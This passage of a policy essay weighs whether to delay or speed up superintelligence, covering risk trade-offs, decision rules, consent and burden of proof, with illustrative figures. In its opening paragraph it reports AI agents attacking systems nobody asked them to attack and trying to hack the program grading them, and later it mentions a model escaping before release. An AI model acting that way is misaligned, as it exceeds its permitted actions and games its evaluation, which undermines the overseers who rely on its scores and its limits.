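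The signatories claim that superintelligence could do great harm, from mass unemployment to human extinction. Expert forecasts provide moderate evidence for this, and events since have strengthened it. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage.

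The text contains no evidence on the other steps. A prohibition lowers AI risk only if countries obey it and researchers use the time well. It lowers total risk only if AI risk falls by more than the other risks that superintelligence would have reduced in the meantime. According to the preamble, AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, but it contains no estimate of what people would lose by waiting, and neither condition for lifting the prohibition depends on that loss.

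The omission may matter little at first but a lot later. Suppose existential risk from other new technologies is 0.08% a year, the figure given earlier, and a safe superintelligence would end it. Ten years of prohibition would then add about 0.8 percentage points of risk. If AI risk starts at 10% and ten years of research halves it, the ban removes far more risk than it adds. But once AI risk has fallen below 0.8%, another ten years can't remove as much risk as they add, even if scientists still disagree. A broad consensus could easily take that long, because a few sceptical experts can hold it up indefinitely.

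In the signatories' defence, a text of a few lines, written so that people with very different politics could sign it, has no room for a calculation. The signatories also distinguish superintelligence from AI tools, so vaccine designers could keep using and improving tools that fall short of it. The harm from waiting might therefore be quite small, but somebody has to estimate it. Governments could repair the proposal by reviewing the ban every two years and comparing the remaining AI risk with the harm from two more years of waiting.

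### When to stop tracing side effects

Side effects have their own side effects. Faster AI might lead to cheaper medicines, then to longer lives, more travel and faster-spreading epidemics. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom advised officials to ignore some important consequences, because nobody can trace them all and other agencies would protect the interests left out. Wiener replies that many interests have no agency protecting them, especially those of the wider public and of disenfranchised groups such as minorities. He would also limit analysis, stopping once the burden of further study outweighs the harm from the mistakes it prevents.

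This runs into a paradox, because an analyst has to study an effect to learn roughly how big it is, but has to know roughly how big it is to tell whether it is worth studying. She can't just stop after the first few links in the chain, because a later effect may be larger than an earlier one. Deciding how long to deliberate also takes deliberation. Wiener concludes that mathematics won't settle the matter and recommends "reasonable consideration", for instance a quick first analysis to help decide whether to do a full one.

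The ceilings used for asteroids and volcanoes offer a partial way out, since it is usually much cheaper to find an upper limit than to make an estimate. They suggest a rule:

1. List the possible effects, good and bad, and give each a generous upper limit.
2. Set aside those that couldn't reverse the decision even if they all reached their limits in the same direction.
3. Study the rest, starting with the one most likely to change the decision for the least effort.
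4. Stop when the next study would cost more than it is likely to save.

In the earlier example, a five-year speed-up raised total risk by about 0.4 percentage points. Accounting for large asteroids could change that figure by less than 0.0001 points, so the analyst can ignore them. She has to study how speed affects AI risk, because that could change the figure by a full point.

The main drawback of gathering more evidence is often the delay. Suppose a study would delay the decision by six months, during which other dangers add 0.04 points of risk. If the study has a 20% chance of preventing a mistake that would add 0.4 points, it lowers risk by 0.08 points on average. That is more than the delay adds, so the decision-maker should wait for it. A second six-month study with only a 5% chance of preventing the same mistake would lower risk by 0.02 points on average, which is less than the delay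 adds, so she should decide without it.

The rule can't account for an effect that nobody has thought of. The easiest safeguard is to show the list to people who dislike the likely decision and ask them to add to it.

### Four ways to decide

Suppose the analyst has stopped studying the question and the estimates still span a wide range. The table below gives invented figures for the total chance of an existential catastrophe if superintelligence arrives on the baseline date and if it arrives five years earlier.

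| | If AI is easy to control | If AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Five years sooner | 0.1% | 12.0% |
| Baseline date | 0.5% | 10.4% |

**Expected value.** She multiplies each risk by the chance of its column and picks the row with the lower total. Going faster lowers the risk by 0.4 points if AI is easy to control and raises it by 1.6 points if AI is hard to control, so it is better only if the chance that AI is hard to control is below 20%. If half the experts she trusts put that chance at 5% and half at 50%, the average is 27.5% and she should keep to the baseline. If three-quarters of them say 5%, the average is about 16% and she should go faster. The method always gives an answer, but here the answer depends on which experts she consults.

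Agencies often set a **maximum acceptable risk**, such as a highest tolerable chance of cancer. Such limits work well when refusing carries almost no risk, as with a food colouring that people can do without. Here, a limit of 1% would rule out both rows at an average of 27.5%, since each has an expected risk above 3%. A limit is more useful for a single step, such as releasing one model, where the developer can keep using the previous model instead.

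**Avoiding the worst outcome.** This rule favours the baseline because the worst figure in the table, 12%, occurs with faster development. It would do so even if the chance that AI is hard to control were one in a million. The rule is also easy to manipulate, because whoever lists the scenarios can decide the result. For example, someone could make it favour speed by adding a third column in which terrible new weapons appear soon and only AI can stop them, with a risk of 5% if AI comes sooner and 15% if it doesn't.

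Waiting keeps options open, because people can end a delay but probably can't regain control of a superintelligence that has escaped it. Suppose the analyst can wait one year and then learn whether AI is easy or hard to control. The wait adds 0.08 percentage points of risk if AI is easy to control. In that case, she then brings AI forward by the remaining four years. If AI is hard to control, she keeps to the baseline. With a 27.5% chance that it is hard, her expected risk is about 3.0%, compared with 3.2% for committing to the baseline now and 3.4% for going faster now.

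The last approach is the most attractive of the four when the evidence is improving quickly, as it is with AI. But it has an advantage only if people learn something useful during the year. Delay can have irreversible effects too. People die in the meantime, a rival may take the lead for good, and a temporary ban may become permanent.

### Precaution on both sides

Many people would say that governments should be cautious and stop a technology that might kill everyone. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that Amodei is offering to slow to about 85 km/h, but that the driver needs to stop.

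A driver heading toward a canyon is safe if she stops, because the canyon is the only danger she faces. But if engineered pandemics or nuclear war are also possible, and AI might prevent them, then caution about AI is a reason to stop developing it, while caution about these other risks is a reason to hurry.

Wiener makes this criticism of "better safe than sorry" in general. He thinks the maxim accounts for the danger of doing nothing but not for the dangers of protective measures. He quotes Howard Margolis's description of the usual double standard, in which officials treat the target risk as at least as bad as "the most ephemeral evidence could support" but count a countervailing risk only if hard evidence proves it. Either side of the AI debate can easily apply this double standard, with pandemics as the target risk for advocates of speed and AI as the target risk for advocates of delay.

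The medical rule "first, do no harm" fails for the same reason. In Britain in the mid-1800s, infection killed between 25% and 60% of civilian amputation patients. Surgeons operated anyway, often because gangrene or a severe fracture was likely to kill the patient. Joseph Lister's antiseptics later cut the death rate in one hospital from 45% to 15%. Waiting for antiseptics made sense only for patients who could safely wait, which excluded those with spreading gangrene.

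Defenders of precaution have a good reply. Most pandemics and wars would leave survivors who could rebuild, while an uncontrolled superintelligence might not. Clean air, vaccine factories and arms control can also reduce the risks from pandemics and war, but there may be no way to make superintelligence safe without more time. On this view, people should slow AI down and spend heavily on these other defences while they wait.

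I find this reply persuasive against speeding up the whole field. It is weaker when the other risk is engineered pathogens, since some of those might also leave no survivors, and it doesn't justify a ban with no end. Lifland proposes a more careful plan, which includes a condition for changing course. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume as slowly as possible if China is determined to race regardless.

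### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

People care about more than the expected number of deaths, as Sunstein argued, and they particularly mind risks that they dread or didn't choose. Wiener cites a survey in which people considered death from cancer about twice as bad as an equally likely death from an acute injury.

An analyst can account for people's greater aversion to some kinds of death by giving those deaths a higher weight. Suppose a speed-up would cut the risk of a natural pandemic by 0.5 percentage points and raise the risk of an equally deadly AI catastrophe by 0.3 points. If all deaths count equally, the benefit outweighs the added risk. If people think it is twice as bad to die from a danger that a company imposed on them, the 0.3 counts as 0.6 and the added risk outweighs the benefit. This extra weight counts against speed only when the danger being reduced is natural,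 because an engineered pandemic is also dreaded, involuntary and man-made.

The gains and losses fall on different people. Someone with a fatal illness has the most to gain from AI arriving a few years sooner. A healthy child has more years to lose if it goes wrong, and can probably wait for the cures. Shareholders profit from speed in a way that most people exposed to the danger don't. People in poor countries face the same risk of extinction as everyone else and, if the COVID-19 vaccines are a guide, would be the last to receive any protection AI provides. Amodei has written that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI did little to help the developing world.

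AI companies are exposing billions of people to a danger those people never accepted, which is a strong objection to developing AI faster. The sick didn't agree to a delay either. Endangering someone is morally different from failing to rescue them as soon as possible, but that difference matters less when a government forbids the rescue.

Unanimous consent is impossible, so the realistic options are votes, treaties and representative surveys. Signatories to the call for a prohibition demand public support of this kind, and their range of political views makes the demand more credible. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, among them. But people who sign a petition are self-selected, and one country's legislature can't consent for another country.

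### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is weak, the outcome often depends on who has to produce it. American law puts that burden on the makers of drugs and pesticides, who need approval before they can sell their products. For many other products, a regulator has to show that the product is dangerous. Wiener notes that a slow investigation makes people wait longer for the benefits if companies need permission first, and leaves people exposed to the danger if they don't.

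Amodei wants different requirements for AI and for what it produces. He would regulate the most capable models like aircraft, requiring outside testing and letting the government block or reverse their release. For medicines that AI helps design, he is more worried that regulators will be too slow. He wants them to decide now what it would take for computer simulations to replace some tests on animals and people.

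That division is sensible. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, profits from it, and exposes outsiders to harm that may be irreversible, so it should have to show that going faster is safe enough. Since a model can escape before its release, that burden should begin before training. By contrast, a new vaccine that fails usually harms far fewer people, most of whom chose to take it, and its maker can withdraw it.

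People who want a long prohibition should also estimate the losses it would cause, explain how researchers would use the time, and say what evidence would justify ending it. Neither side should have to prove that its proposal is risk-free, because every option carries some risk.

The answer can change over time, whichever side has the burden of proof. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1853, when the disease was a common cause of death, and voluntary again in 1948, after the vaccine had begun to cause more cases of smallpox than the nearly extinct virus did.
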